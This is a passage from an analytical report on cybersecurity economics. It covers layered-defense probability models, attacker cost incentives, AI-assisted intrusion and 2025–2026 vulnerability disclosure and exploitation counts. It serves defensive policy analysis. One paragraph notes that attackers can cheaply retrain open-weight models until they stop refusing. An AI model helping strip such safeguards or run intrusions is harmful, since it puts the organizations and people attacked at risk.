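In the blockade model, an attacker who fails learns nothing from the failure. Lohn's last model drops this assumption. Once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker until the defenders detect the intrusion, remove the attacker and repair everything. If each attempt breaks the current layer with probability p, an attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before getting through n layers. If defenders detect each attempt with probability d, Lohn's formula for the chance that at least one of A attackers gets through is

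L = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p))^A

In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes 20 attempts to break on average, and defenders detect 5% of attempts. The average attacker fails 285 times and has about one chance in 2.2 million of escaping notice every time. The chance that any of the 100,000 succeeds is then 4.4%. Doubling the layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate would cut that chance to roughly one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers would only about double it. But if the detection rate slips from 5% to 4%, the formula gives a 59% chance of a breach.

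The formula behind the 4.4% figure simplifies by treating every attacker as needing the average number of attempts. Some attackers would be lucky and need far fewer, and they are the most likely to escape detection. When an attempt is as likely to succeed as to be detected, an attacker has a 51% chance of breaking each layer before being caught, and about one attacker in 22,000 would break all 15 layers. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would be expected to succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is 99%.

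When luck is included, Lohn's own assumptions require 22 layers instead of 15 to keep the risk below 5%. His broader conclusion still holds, since 26 layers are enough even if the number of attackers rises tenfold to a million. But the example is much less reassuring than it looks, and better detection reduces the risk less than his formula implies. With 15 layers, doubling the detection rate to 10% leaves a breach risk of about 1%.

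The model also omits one effect that would help attackers and one that would help defenders. Attackers might tell one another which defenses they have broken. When defenders reset a password or patch a flaw because of one intruder, they also stop every other attacker who was relying on it.

Lohn has sounded less hopeful elsewhere. In an op-ed summarized in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned that defense in depth was breaking down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. His models support that warning only if defenders can't add layers or improve them.

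### When layers fail together

All of these results assume that layers fail independently. A formula in *CivicShield* (2026), a paper on protecting government chatbots, gives a rough idea of what happens when they don't:

P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1 − ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

Here ρ runs from 0, when the layers are fully independent, to 1, when they act as a single layer. If all layers are equally strong, n layers are equivalent to n(1 − ρ) + ρ independent ones, so ten layers with ρ at 0.5 are equivalent to 5.5. With p at 43%, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 0.02% for ten fully independent layers to about 1%. The formula interpolates between the two extremes and isn't based on data from real intrusions, so it is better for showing the size of the problem than for predicting it.

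A stolen login can cause a more severe failure, because it may defeat several layers that all check the user's identity. Security Management's *A Recent Cyberattack Nearly Ran Itself* describes a campaign against 30 institutions in which an AI system stole login credentials and moved deep into connected systems. Suppose one attempt in a thousand yields a login or a flaw that opens every layer at once. Each attempt then has at least a 0.1% chance of success, however many layers the defender adds. A thousand such attempts bring the risk of a breach back to 63%, the same as for a thousand entry points with no layers.

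Some systems have few layers of defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read other people's private information from web servers. Those servers existed to answer requests from the public and often held many users' data together, so an attacker had little else to get past. Growth in online services adds entry points of this kind, and the weakest-link formula fits them better than the layered one.

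Adding layers also has drawbacks. Lohn notes that they can slow work down, annoy users and cost money. Layers can also fail in ways that hurt the people they protect, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that raises an alarm whenever any layer flags an event, and whose human analysts can review only so many alarms in a given time. The weakest-link formula therefore applies to false alarms too. If each of ten independent layers wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, the system flags 9.6% of them. AI could help, since a defender who can check more false alarms with little effort can also use more sensitive layers.

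### Depending on other people's defenses

An organization with good layers of defense may still trust a supplier that has none. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied how depending on others' security changes the incentive to invest in protection. They began with airlines, which can screen their own bags carefully and still load one that another airline failed to check. They compared this with computer security and other cases, and found that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

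Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a break-in through its own systems and can pay to eliminate that risk. Each unprotected partner also has a 2% chance of passing a break-in on to it. With no partners, protection lowers the firm's risk by ten percentage points. With 100 unprotected partners, there is only a 13% chance that none of them passes on a break-in, so protecting its own systems lowers the firm's total risk by just 1.3 points. The firm might reasonably decide not to pay, which makes protection less worthwhile for its partners too. In this model, adding connections harms security partly by reducing firms' incentive to protect themselves.

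The calculation assumes that a second break-in does no further harm. That assumption suits a plane crash or a bankruptcy better than data theft, which a firm can suffer repeatedly. If every break-in costs money, a firm's protection keeps its full value however careless its partners are. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to parties that differ from one another and gives conditions for "tipping", in which one party's decision to invest leads others to follow. A large supplier that protects itself could therefore give everyone connected to it more reason to invest in protection.

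### How infections spread as a network grows

Self-spreading programs raise the related question of whether a larger network makes an outbreak more likely. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* uses a standard model from the study of disease, in which healthy machines catch an infection from infected neighbors, and infected machines recover and can catch it again. Here the spreading rate λ is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. On a network where every machine has about six links, an infection dies out unless λ exceeds roughly 0.17.

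The internet is closer to a scale-free network, in which most machines have few links and a few hubs have many. The physicists simulated such networks with up to 8.5 million machines and an average of six links each. They found no threshold, so an infection with any spreading rate λ could persist, but a slow-spreading infection reached few machines. The infected share was approximately 2e^(−1/(3λ)), or 7% of machines at a λ of 0.1 and 0.25% at 0.05.

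This matched a puzzling pattern in the records of 814 real computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most strains disappeared quickly, but the survivors lingered at low levels, with a typical lifetime of about 14 months for some types and six to nine months for others. Antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks, so the delay was mostly in getting people to use it.

In the simulations, the share of machines infected did not depend on the size of the network. Ten times as many machines meant ten times as many infections, but the same risk to each machine. Strains did survive longer on larger networks, and the physicists suggested that virus lifetimes might increase as the internet expanded.

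The threshold is missing partly because of the assumption that links form at random. Real networks are more clustered, meaning a machine's neighbors are more often linked to each other. According to *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, strong clustering of the kind found in the internet restores a threshold that an infection must spread fast enough to exceed.

Where the defenses go also matters more than how many there are. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) reviews a model of a growing network in which protecting machines at random failed to eradicate a virus, while protecting 20% of the hubs prevented infection. Defenders can use this result if they know which machines are hubs, but hubs are also attractive targets. In software, widely used code packages and developer platforms are the hubs. In 2025 a self-replicating worm called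 Shai-Hulud spread through such platforms, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026).

AI may change the shape of the network. Lohn (2025) suggests that if people reach most information through a few AI companies, the internet could become organized around a small number of hubs. That would create more single points of failure but let defenders focus on fewer places. Alternatively, devices that run their own AI models might need fewer connections, and some could leave the network entirely.

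### Shared software

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* about a different kind of dependence. Microsoft then supplied 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States, so most machines had the same flaws. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread from one computer to the next because they had to guess very little about their targets. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but not against an attack that works equally well on the spare. *CyberInsecurity* proposed using several kinds of system, for the same reason that farmers plant more than one crop.

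They also argued that new machines were appearing mainly in homes and offices, where users had little security training, and that attackers could hijack those machines to attack others. If a constant fraction of computers can be hijacked, the computing power available to attackers grows with the network.

Shared software can make machines fail together, which changes the result of the weakest-link formula. Take 1,000 machines, each with a 0.1% chance of a break-in. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance of at least one break-in, but almost no chance of more than five. If they are identical and always fail together, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99.9% chance that none do. Either way, the expected number of break-ins is one. An organization that can survive a few break-ins but not a total collapse should prefer variety, while one that keeps the same secret on every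 machine should prefer uniformity, because a single break-in is as bad as a thousand.

The industry analyst Gartenberg doubted that variety would help much. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, he argued that any popular system attracts attackers and that interconnection is the real weakness. He pointed out that Macintosh users had regular virus problems when Apple's market share was larger. This is a fair objection to replacing one dominant system with another, but several systems of similar popularity would still limit how far any one worm could spread.

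Some variety is also possible without changing suppliers. Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would scramble code in Windows Vista so that copies differed, and Dan Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer, Jardine and Leverett later applied the argument to the wider internet in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*. They argue that as users and business concentrate on a few firms, risk moves toward those hubs and the danger of system-wide failures increases.

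AI could add to this uniformity. Lohn observes that if a few AI systems write most new code, the same mistakes may appear in products from unrelated companies, and a weakness in a widely used AI defender could expose all its customers at once. He thinks developers could counter this by instructing the systems to vary their work, which is easier than getting thousands of human programmers to vary theirs.

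### Skill and cost

Lohn's 2025 paper collects nine arguments from the literature for each side. He asks how AI might alter each argument, but doesn't judge which side they favor overall.

| Proposed advantages of defenders | Proposed advantages of attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the systems that attackers must enter | One success is enough |
| They can limit the damage and recover | They choose the target |
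| They can watch their own networks | They choose the time |
| They can supply more computing power locally | They choose the goal |
| Attackers must get past every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders must keep systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses |
| Attacks are usually illegal | Defenders depend on shared components |

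Attackers need only one successful campaign, but that campaign must get past every defense, so the two entries that seem to contradict each other are both true. In the blockade formula, N is the number of campaigns and n is the number of defenses. Growth also affects other entries. It adds targets and shared components to attack, but it also adds defenders who can share what they learn, so companies can warn each other about attacks they have seen.

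Lohn expects AI to leave defenders with more code and services to protect. He also expects it to help small organizations configure their systems properly and to clean up neglected code that nobody wants to review. Because these effects oppose each other, he concludes that no single answer applies to the whole field.

Rebecca Slayton puts more weight on how well people run their systems. Her Belfer Center brief accepts that complexity helps attackers in principle, because a bigger system has more flaws and defenders are less likely to find each one first. But she argues that the cost of defense also depends on an organization's skill at managing complexity. A competent organization checks its software before release, scans its network continually and installs updates. It can also see far more of its systems than an intruder can. She attributes most failures of defense to poor management.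 In Lohn's terms, good management lowers p and raises λ, so two organizations with the same number of entry points can face very different risks. But skill has to keep up with growth, and some organizations are too small to build many layers.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) measures the balance by comparing each side's benefits minus its costs. Her test case is Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges. She estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Most of the expense was for intelligence about how the centrifuges worked. Engineers often don't write that knowledge down, and more open entry points would not have supplied it.

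One operation against a secret industrial site is weak evidence about ordinary data theft, which Slayton agrees is much easier and cheaper. A high cost also doesn't rule out an attack. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at far more than either spent on attacking or defending it, so a determined attacker might still have thought the operation worth the cost.

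## Models of attacker effort and choice of target

Lohn's formulas calculate how many attacks succeed out of a given number, but they don't explain why anybody attacks a particular system. The choice of target matters because a new system adds to the number of break-ins only if somebody attacks it, and most insecure systems escape attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts. It also cites estimates that criminals hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year.

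The explanation is partly the ratio of users to attackers and partly cost. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) points out that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million attackers by a thousand to one.

### The break-even condition

An attacker who wants money will attack only if the expected gain is larger than the cost:

p × V > C

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and C is the full cost of an attempt, including the cost of finding the target. If an attempt costs $5 and works one time in 100, a success has to bring in more than $500.

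The condition applies to averages, because an attacker usually can't tell in advance which targets will be profitable. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. They assume that 1% of customers do this, and that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. An attacker who tries a million customers then gets into one account. If the account holds $100 and 100 criminals try the same attack, each can expect to make $1 from a million attempts.

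Careless users therefore benefit from the precautions of careful ones. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defense, meaning that the profit from attacking a whole crowd depends on everyone's combined precautions. A bad habit is fairly safe as long as few other people share it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a person whom an attacker has singled out, and Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who act from revenge or curiosity and long campaigns against chosen targets.

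More users can make such an attack profitable if most of its cost is fixed. With a setup cost of $1,500 and a return of $1 per million users, the dog's-name attack loses money against one billion users and makes money against two billion. Growth alone can favor attackers in this way, but only when an attack costs almost nothing per user.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that take a person's time

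Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked raises the cost very little. Spam and computer worms are examples. Any attack that needs work on each target is non-scalable, and its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compared mass attacks with targeted ones using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. In one experiment, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and tailored ones fooled 72%, but a 4.5-fold improvement can't make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people. Herley estimated that personalizing the spam would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message, which is about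 a hundredth of the cost of one second of minimum-wage work.

An attacker who works by hand therefore needs victims who are worth much more than average and a way to recognize them. Herley compares recognizing them to testing for a rare disease. If one target in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker must succeed once in every 20 attempts, the attacker needs a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. An attacker with a sign that reliable would succeed about once in 700 attempts.

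The difficulty of finding a target worth attacking depends on the share of such targets, not on the total number of targets. If the number of connected systems doubles and the new ones resemble the old, the attacker's search is no easier. If the new ones are mostly cheap gadgets with nothing worth stealing, the search gets harder, unless the attacker can easily tell the gadgets apart from other systems.

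### The work-averse attacker

Even an attack that spreads automatically needs an exploit that somebody has to build. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) observe that mass attacks on the web use only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. They propose that attackers avoid building new exploits while the old ones still earn enough.

In their model, an attacker pays a large cost F once to build an exploit and almost nothing to keep using it. Income then falls as owners patch their machines. The attacker postpones a new exploit as long as

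F / (r × N) > δ / (λ + δ) × Δθ

where r is the revenue from one machine, N is the number of machines, λ is the rate at which owners patch, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would open. The left side is the cost of the exploit relative to the revenue from all the machines. The right side is the additional reach, reduced to allow for patching.

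The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second flaw in the same version gives them access to no new machines (Δθ = 0). It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, because F is lower for these, and that they will typically wait more than 100 days before exploiting a new flaw.

The researchers tested these predictions on records from 2009 to 2012 from more than a million computers running Symantec security software. They took pairs of attacks on similar machines and checked whether the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one, a flaw in another version of the same program, or a different flaw in the same version. Reusing the same flaw was most common in all four categories of software. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit. In an earlier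 paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), Allodi and Massacci estimated that an exploit lasts about two years before attackers replace it.

Support for the rest of the model is weaker. The model predicts that attacks on a second flaw in the same version should be the rarest case, and for browser plugins they were. For server software the difference was too small to separate from chance. For Internet Explorer the prediction held only after the researchers removed one pair of flaws with nearly identical exploits. Building the second exploit had taken almost no work, so the exception fits the model, but the researchers reached this explanation only after seeing the data. The coefficients in their regression had the predicted signs, and the regression explained roughly a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The researchers also could not rule out that few attackers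 have the skill to write exploits, which would produce a similar pattern even if attackers were not averse to work.

In the model, the effect of growth depends on which versions the added machines run. More machines running a version that attackers can already break let them keep using the old exploit for longer, while more machines running other versions give them a reason to build a new one. The traditional all-powerful attacker, who uses every flaw, is the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing. The Internet Explorer pair is a small example of attackers behaving that way when the cost falls. If AI makes exploits cheap in general, evidence from 2009 to 2012 that attackers ignore most flaws will be a poor guide to what they do next.

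### How scarce labor dilutes risk

Suppose attackers have enough skilled people for 10,000 hands-on intrusions a year, and there are 10 million organizations. The average organization's yearly risk is then 0.1%. If the number of organizations doubles and the number of attackers doesn't change, there are still 10,000 intrusions, and the average risk falls to 0.05%.

In this case, growth leaves the total unchanged and makes the average organization safer. It may still improve the attackers' return, because they can choose the 10,000 most profitable targets from a list twice as long. A large bank near the top of that list gets little or no benefit from the extra organizations below it.

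If AI raises the attackers' capacity a hundredfold, to a million intrusions a year, the average risk across 20 million organizations is 5%, which is 100 times what it was just before and 50 times what it was at the start. Further growth in the number of organizations would lower this risk too if capacity stayed at a million. But once an intrusion takes hardly any human time, there is no reason for capacity to stay fixed, and attackers can continue until the next target no longer covers its cost. If one organization in 20 is worth attacking each year, doubling the number of organizations to 40 million doubles the break-ins to two million, so growth no longer lowers the average risk, which stays at 5%.

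### Cheap labor and small organizations

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue that AI is moving the world in this direction. They focus on what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such organizations have mostly escaped serious attacks, and some may have reasonably concluded that they weren't worth an attacker's time.

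Murphy and Stone attribute this luck to a shortage of attackers. Intrusions needed skilled people at many steps, many of those people could live comfortably on legal software jobs, and the rest had to worry about arrest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI weakens each of these limits, because an AI agent can run much of an intrusion, coach a beginner through the remaining steps, and hide the habits that investigators use to identify a culprit.

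The break-even condition shows how strong the effect could be. If a hands-on intrusion costs $5,000 in labor and works one time in ten, only targets worth more than $50,000 to the attacker are worth attacking. If an AI agent's attempt costs $50 and works one time in 50, the threshold falls to $2,500, so many more organizations become worth attacking even though the agent fails more often.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the same point about cost in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They add that an exploit for a program with 500 users can cost as much to build as one for a program with 50 million, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Cheaper exploits would remove some of the protection this has given niche programs. An agent that can read a victim's documents and images could also work out what that victim would pay most to protect,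 so AI could raise V as well as lower C. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build attacking agents, confine them to monitored test networks, and use what they learn to train purely defensive agents.

Unreliable AI is less of a problem for criminals than for most other users. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) observes that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. This holds when failed attempts do the attacker little harm, but it is less true when they alert the defenders, as in Lohn's models of detection.

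Small firms may also be worth more to an extortionist than their size suggests. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites a survey of small and medium-sized European firms in which 90% said a security problem would seriously affect their business within a week, and 57% said it would probably put them out of business. A firm in that position has a strong reason to pay a ransom quickly.

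AI makes labor cheaper for defenders too. It can keep an inventory of a company's machines and check new code for flaws, and customers benefit when their software suppliers use such tools well. Murphy and Stone accept this but expect trailing-edge organizations to adopt the tools slowly, because each has to fit them to its own network. They cite Equifax, the US credit bureau from which attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. Years earlier, an audit had listed eight weaknesses in how the company installed patches, but Equifax had not acted on the audit's recommendations. If attacks rise everywhere at once, many firms will also compete for the same few security specialists.

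The argument is a forecast, and its weakest point is the size of the effect. The surveys show that many organizations are badly defended, but not how many attacks were being prevented by the shortage of labor rather than by attackers' other costs.

### What stays scarce

Getting into a system doesn't produce money by itself. If turning a successful intrusion into cash costs M, the condition becomes

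p × (V − M) > C

With M at $4,000, the threshold in the example above is $54,000 for the human attacker and $6,500 for the AI agent. Even if the agent cost nothing, attacking a target worth less than $4,000 would lose money. Once intrusions are cheap, the cost of cashing out largely determines which targets are worth attacking.

That cost has been high. Herley explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. If mules are scarce, as Herley argued in 2010, stealing more passwords mainly lowers the price of passwords. An attack can also cause far more damage than it earns. According to Murphy and Stone, the WannaCry worm of 2017 hit hundreds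 of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. WannaCry is an imperfect example of a business, since the attackers' motive is still unclear and a security researcher cut the outbreak short.

In the earlier example, if criminals could turn only 50,000 intrusions a year into money, they would have little reason to carry out a million. The average risk among 20 million organizations would be 0.25% instead of 5%, and would keep falling as the number of organizations grew. Florêncio and Herley think a bank may get more from improving its fraud detection than from helping customers avoid compromise, because detection protects careful and careless customers alike. It also covers each new customer automatically, so it keeps up with growth better than most defenses.

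Cashing out may get easier. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, removes the need to find a buyer for stolen data. If AI can also pick out the most damaging documents and negotiate with each victim, M will fall along with C. M also doesn't limit attackers who want to spy or cause damage.

The fear of arrest is harder to assess. Investigators have identified attackers by reused code, working hours and careless file names, and AI could remove many of these clues. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to benefit at first and investigators to develop new methods later. But somebody still has to receive the money, which leaves a trail that AI doesn't remove. Criminals may also have been holding back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone doubt that such restraint would survive a large increase in the number of attackers, because they couldn't coordinate or predict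 the damage they would cause. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

AI companies partly control attackers' access to strong AI models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Zhuo and colleagues argue that these controls fail against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, because an attacker can cheaply retrain such a model until it stops refusing. Restrictions on the best models may therefore limit the quality of an attacker's AI more than they prevent the attacker from having one. A weaker model may have almost no chance against a well-defended organization, which would make the restrictions valuable there, but they may matter much less for a neglected one. If the weaker model in the example succeeded only once in 500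 attempts at the same $50 per attempt, the threshold would be $29,000, still little more than half of what a human attacker would need.

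## Counts of disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities

If AI makes exploits easier to develop, attackers should start using flaws that once weren't worth the effort. Public counts of disclosed flaws and of flaws that attackers are known to have used provide a rough check. Both counts rose sharply in 2026.

### Disclosed flaws since 2020

The security researcher Jerry Gamblin counted 14,287 disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) for 2020 (*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU lists 48,150 for 2025. By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026), and CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning. Both counts are about twice the total for all of 2025.

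NIST (2026), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the yearly totals. A 263% increase to 48,150 in 2025 implies about 13,300 in 2020. Gamblin's figure for 2020 gives an increase of 237%, and his counts run low. He has 4,283 CVEs for January 2026, while Google has 5,045. If NIST meant that the 2025 total was 263% of the 2020 total, then 2020 had about 18,300 and the increase was 163%. The yearly total therefore grew to between 2.6 and 3.6 times its 2020 level.

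In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE program, published a paper on the quality of the program's records. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the paper gave a total of more than 67,000 CVEs for the year to September 18 and cited a projection of 96,000 by the end of December. The actual total passed 96,000 by mid-November. The counts come from different trackers, but together they imply about 30,000 new records in eight weeks, or roughly 16,000 a month.

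Earlier forecasts were further off. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast a median of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). In May, Gamblin projected 65,632. If the pace since mid-September continues, the 2026 total will exceed 120,000, which is above the top of FIRST's interval.

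### Why the counts rose

A rising CVE count can reflect more thorough record-keeping, as well as more flaws and more searching. Gamblin found good evidence of better record-keeping in the data for January to April 2026. The code-hosting company GitHub published 4,313 CVEs in those months, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. That increase made up more than half of all growth in the records. Much of it came from GitHub giving CVE numbers to open-source flaws already listed in its own database. VulnCheck, which also assigns numbers to flaws that no other organization has claimed, went from 26 CVEs to 837.

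Gamblin also predicted how many of these records would be "actionable", meaning that the flaw was on CISA's list of exploited flaws or that a standard scoring system put its chance of exploitation above 10%. He expected 10,800 records from GitHub and VulnCheck between May and December, and predicted that only 69 would qualify. That is 0.6%, though attackers use only a small share of any large batch of flaws.

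By the autumn, AI seems to have been the main cause. Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who attributed "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching. This is an expert's judgment, as no complete count of AI-found flaws exists. VulnCheck had credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November 9, about 0.5% of the year's total, so if Bressers is right, most of the effect must come from the many other researchers and companies that use AI tools.

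Many of the flaws that AI finds are old. Gamblin cites 271 long-standing bugs that an Anthropic model found in the Firefox browser. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and searchers find 50 of them in one year and 100 in the next. The annual number of CVEs doubles even though the program has no new code. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, D has risen and N has not, which helps defenders as long as owners install the patches.

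A handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, also accounted for many of the year's disclosures, according to Google researchers cited in *Google* (Greig, 2026). Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update alone (Carrier Management, 2026), though customers without Oracle software would have had none of those patches to install. If each flaw had been a new CVE, Oracle would have accounted for 14% of that month's disclosures.

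CVE records have become harder to use. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details such as severity scores and product lists to every CVE. It had processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear its backlog. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, told CyberScoop that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records don't identify the affected software in a form computers can read (Starks, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, 2026). An organization that relies on automatic matching may therefore miss a publicly disclosed flaw in its own systems. CISA's paper suggests ways to measure record quality but sets no targets. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to set priorities by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of their systems and the harm a break-in would do.

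### Google's study of exploited flaws

The fullest comparison of disclosure with exploitation is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). It covers flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 and records which ones attackers had used. It also includes the researchers' own risk ratings, which differ from the standard severity scores. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the researchers, told Greig that a high-risk flaw lets attackers do notable, direct harm without overcoming any major obstacle. Attackers can usually exploit such a flaw reliably and on a wide scale.

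Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). That came to 141 exploited flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

The table gives monthly figures for both years. The 2025 disclosure figure uses CVE.ICU's total, and the 2026 figure is calculated from Google's ratio of one in 431. The other rows use Google's counts.

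| Average per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed flaws | 4,000 | 7,600 | +90% |
| Exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 | +67% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| Exploited n-days | about 3 | about 7 | more than doubled |
| Exploited flaws rated high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | fourfold |
| Other exploited flaws | 8.3 | 8.3 | none |

Exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure, but the share of disclosed vulnerabilities that were exploited stayed roughly level, at about 0.26% in 2025 and 0.23% in 2026. The 2026 share may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws disclosed in August. VulnCheck also finds a steady share, but its figure is about 1.4%, six times as high. The two companies evidently differ in what they count as exploitation.

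A steady share is consistent with the work-averse attacker of the previous section. The figures Allodi, Massacci and Williams reported for mass attacks on the web work out to 0.2% of known flaws, close to Google's figure despite the different data and period. If AI had made most exploits take almost no work, the share should have risen. So far it has not, but the number of exploited flaws has risen, and that number matters to an owner who must patch before attackers arrive.

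The last two rows show that high-risk flaws account for all the growth in exploitation, with 28 exploited in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but still made up only about 3% of the total. At that share, attackers exploited roughly one in 25 high-risk flaws and one in 900 of the rest. The contrast may be exaggerated if Google's analysts sometimes raise a flaw's rating after learning that attackers are using it. Still, it suggests that the danger grew less than the doubling of all disclosures would imply, but more than the steady share of flaws exploited would.

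Google attributed most of the growth in exploitation to n-days, though they account for only slightly more than half of the increase in the monthly figures. It thought attackers might be using AI to analyze patches, public notices and sample exploits, and so to build working attacks quickly. This is conjecture, since the counts don't record which tools attackers used. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that zero-days jumped to 22 in August. The other seven months averaged about nine, only slightly more than in 2025, so the apparent rise in zero-days depends heavily on one month.

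Attackers also concentrated on exposed points of entry. About 14% of the exploited flaws were in security appliances, such as firewalls, and other devices at the edge of a network. Google rated over 65% of these flaws high or critical risk. The devices face the internet by design, so they are part of the attack surface that an outsider can reach without first breaking into anything else.

### How flaws found by AI differ

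Google compared some flaws that AI had probably discovered with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine (remote code execution), compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low-risk and 58% medium-risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the others. About 3% of each group received a higher rating, so the AI-found flaws were no more likely to be among the most dangerous on Google's scale.

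The researchers think the difference largely reflects where people point the tools. Research programs tend to direct AI agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between ordinary users and administrators, where a flaw is likely to matter. Human researchers who examined only that code might have found a similar mix.

The comparison also depends on people recording when AI found a flaw, which they rarely do. CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery, so some AI-found flaws must be in the comparison group. That would make the measured difference too small if the flaws not credited to AI resemble the credited ones. But people may be more likely to mention AI when the flaw is impressive, which would make the difference too large.

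Attackers used at least one of these flaws, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within days of its disclosure. Google regards such cases as an early sign rather than an established trend. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had used 1% of AI-discovered flaws, and one of its researchers concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That is slightly below the 1.4% VulnCheck gives for all flaws, so it doesn't suggest that attackers favor the flaws AI finds. However, many of these flaws were new in July, and attackers may use more of them later.

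### Zero-days and CISA's list over a longer period

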